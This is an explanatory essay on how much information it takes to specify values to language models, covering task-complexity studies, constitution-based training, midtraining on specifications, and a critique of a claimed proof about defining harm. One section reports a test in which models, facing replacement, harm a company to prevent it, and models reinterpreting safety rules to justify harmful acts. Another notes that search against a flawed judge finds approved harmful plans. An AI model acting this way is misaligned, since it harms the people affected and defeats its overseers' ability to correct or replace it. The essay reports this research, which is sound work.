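A trained model starts with some candidate concepts more probable than others. If it gives the intended concept a probability of 1/4, people need to supply only 2 bits to specify it. A concept like "good poems are about the sun", with a probability of perhaps one in a million, would take about 20 bits. Pretraining therefore reduces the number of bits needed to specify familiar concepts, but it can do the same for familiar concepts that are wrong.

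### How little can change a trained model

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured the information needed to adapt real models. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights θ:

C(T, δ | θ) = min {length of P : score of P with θ ≥ δ}

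Nobody can compute this minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested programs containing examples, instructions or changes to the weights, and they used the model itself to compress the text. Without such a program, none of their pretrained models solved more than 29.6 per cent of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the largest model to 72.2 per cent. The best scores on instruction following took programs of just over 10 million bits.

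These figures leave out the standard software libraries that the programs used. They also measure what it takes to reach a benchmark score, and a short program that reaches that score may still do something unintended outside the benchmark.

Changes to the weights can be even smaller. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) adjusted a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by training only 13 numbers, or 26 bytes. Reinforcement learning raised its score on school maths from 76 to 91 per cent, while training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions raised it to only 83 per cent. They suggest that a worked solution contains many irrelevant details, which the model has no way to separate from the relevant ones, whereas a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

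Another comparison in the same paper puts the untrained model at 88.2 per cent on this benchmark, so the gain is smaller than it looks. Part of it may come from learning the expected format. The 26 bytes measure the change to the model, not the amount of feedback used to find that change. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most 1 bit per attempt, and the model made about 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four tries each, three times over), so training used up to 90,000 bits of feedback.

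### Whether understanding values makes them easy to specify

Human values are much harder to score than school maths. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building. A genie could grant the wish by throwing her out of the building. The wish leaves out that she should live and not be badly burned, and much else.

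In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that language models had made this part of the problem easier. Researchers at MIRI had expected two difficulties: writing down an explicit function that ranks outcomes as people would, and getting an AI to pursue it. Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an ordinary person, and would do so when asked. Its answers could therefore serve as the explicit function, which can be specified by the short instruction "ask the model whether this outcome is good" even if a full description of human values is enormously long.

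Barnett's main point, restated a year later, was that many people around 2015 worried that an AI would follow a flawed instruction too literally, but language models usually do what the user meant. Barnett did not claim that MIRI had expected AI to misunderstand human values, or that GPT-4 cares about them.

Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* rejecting the reading that superintelligences would find human values hard to understand or predict. He writes that their complexity matters because it bears on what one must get such a system to want. A system can represent a concept accurately without acting on it.

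*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a middle position. It accepts that a model can know a concept without being motivated by it, but argues that concepts such as honesty and helpfulness are more likely to shape models' motivations because models learn them so early. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make our ancestors value reproductive fitness, because they had no concept of it.

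Barnett is right that a function with roughly human judgement is now available, and that this removes an obstacle. But a better model also shortens the description of rival goals, such as "do what people will approve of", so the intended goal does not necessarily become simpler relative to them. And a function that is reliable on ordinary cases can fail when a system searches for high scores. If the function wrongly approves one in 1,000 harmful plans, a system that tries 10,000 of them will find about ten that pass.

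### Training on a written specification

Developers now use functions much like the one Barnett described. They write down the behaviour they want in a specification or constitution, and a language model judges whether answers comply. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. Train the model on synthetic documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings.
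2. Have a model answer questions with the constitution in view, keep the answers that comply, and train on them without showing the constitution.
3. Use reinforcement learning, with a reward from another model that checks each answer against the constitution.

Real specifications are long. According to *Constitutional adapters* (2026), the 2026 version of the constitution for Anthropic's Claude has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens.

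*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a document can determine how a model generalizes from ambiguous examples. The examples expressed tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, that fit a general liking for affordable things but also one for American things. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model on documents that explained the tastes by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese examples. The first copy then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on political questions.

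Both explanations predicted the cheese examples equally well, so the examples could not distinguish between them. The documents supplied the missing information, which was in effect a single choice between two values. Conveying so little information to a model can still take a lot of text. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens of documents for their main experiments.

In those experiments, models managed a company's email, discovered that the company might replace them, and had the chance to do harm to prevent it. The figures show how often the models behaved badly.

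| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either treatment | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

Neither the documents alone nor the examples alone came close to the combined result, which supports the distinction between knowing a specification and acting on it. Some models trained on bare rules reinterpreted their safety policies to justify harmful actions. In Qwen2.5, adding explanations of the rules' purpose reduced this from 20 to 2 per cent of cases, while adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12 per cent. The documents also cut the number of examples needed for comparable results by a factor of 10 to 60. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents.

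OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reported a negative result. The researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another copy on documents about AIs that behave badly. After further training on maths, code and reasoning, the two copies still differed on questions close to the documents. They showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations, and no difference on average in tasks where the model acted as an agent. On some tests, the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour did better.

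The studies are compatible because OpenAI used stories about fictional AIs instead of explanations of a specification, and did not follow the stories with examples of the intended behaviour. Together, the studies suggest that documents help when later training makes them useful, and that their influence may otherwise fade.

### Is a complete specification of harm impossible?

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims to prove that no specification can ever capture harm completely. Let O be whether a case is truly harmful and R the information that the specification encodes. The central theorem holds that whenever harm is defined outside the specification,

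I(O; R) < H(O)

so the specification always carries less information about harm than there is to know. The proof sketch has two steps. Because O is external, it contains information that R lacks. But a perfect specification would determine O completely, which contradicts this.

The first step assumes the conclusion. Mutual information can never exceed H(O), but it can equal H(O), and being external does not prevent that. If someone tosses a fair coin and writes the result in a notebook, the entry and the toss share the full 1 bit, even though the coin is outside the notebook. A specification of harm has to settle only one fact about each case. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about its territory, but a map can still mark every capital city correctly.

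Young also argues from ambiguity that some gap must always remain. If half of a population counts emotional distress as harm and half does not, the meaning of "harm" has an entropy of 1 bit. But positive entropy shows only that something remains to be specified, and a designer can supply that bit by writing "including emotional distress". If the designer has not decided whether distress counts, the specification is incomplete because it has no intention to capture yet.

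The paper proposes the ratio I(O; R)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning better alignment. But relabelling does not change the ratio, so a rule that labelled every harmful action safe and every safe action harmful would get a perfect score of 1.

A sound argument for impossibility would have to be about the length of the specification. A text of 10,000 bits can distinguish at most 2^10,000 ways of classifying cases, so if harm followed no pattern across 20,000 yes-or-no cases, no such text could classify them all correctly. But harm does have patterns, and a specification can rely on a reader who already knows what "injury" and "consent" mean. The inequality does not show whether there are too many exceptions to write down, because that depends on the nature of harm and on what readers already understand.

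Young acknowledges that the proof depends on assumptions about external reference that others could challenge. The paper's practical advice does not depend on the theorem: systems should recognise when their specification may not apply and act cautiously in those cases. Even if Alice's reward had covered lava correctly, the robot would have had good reason to be careful, because she had never tested it there.
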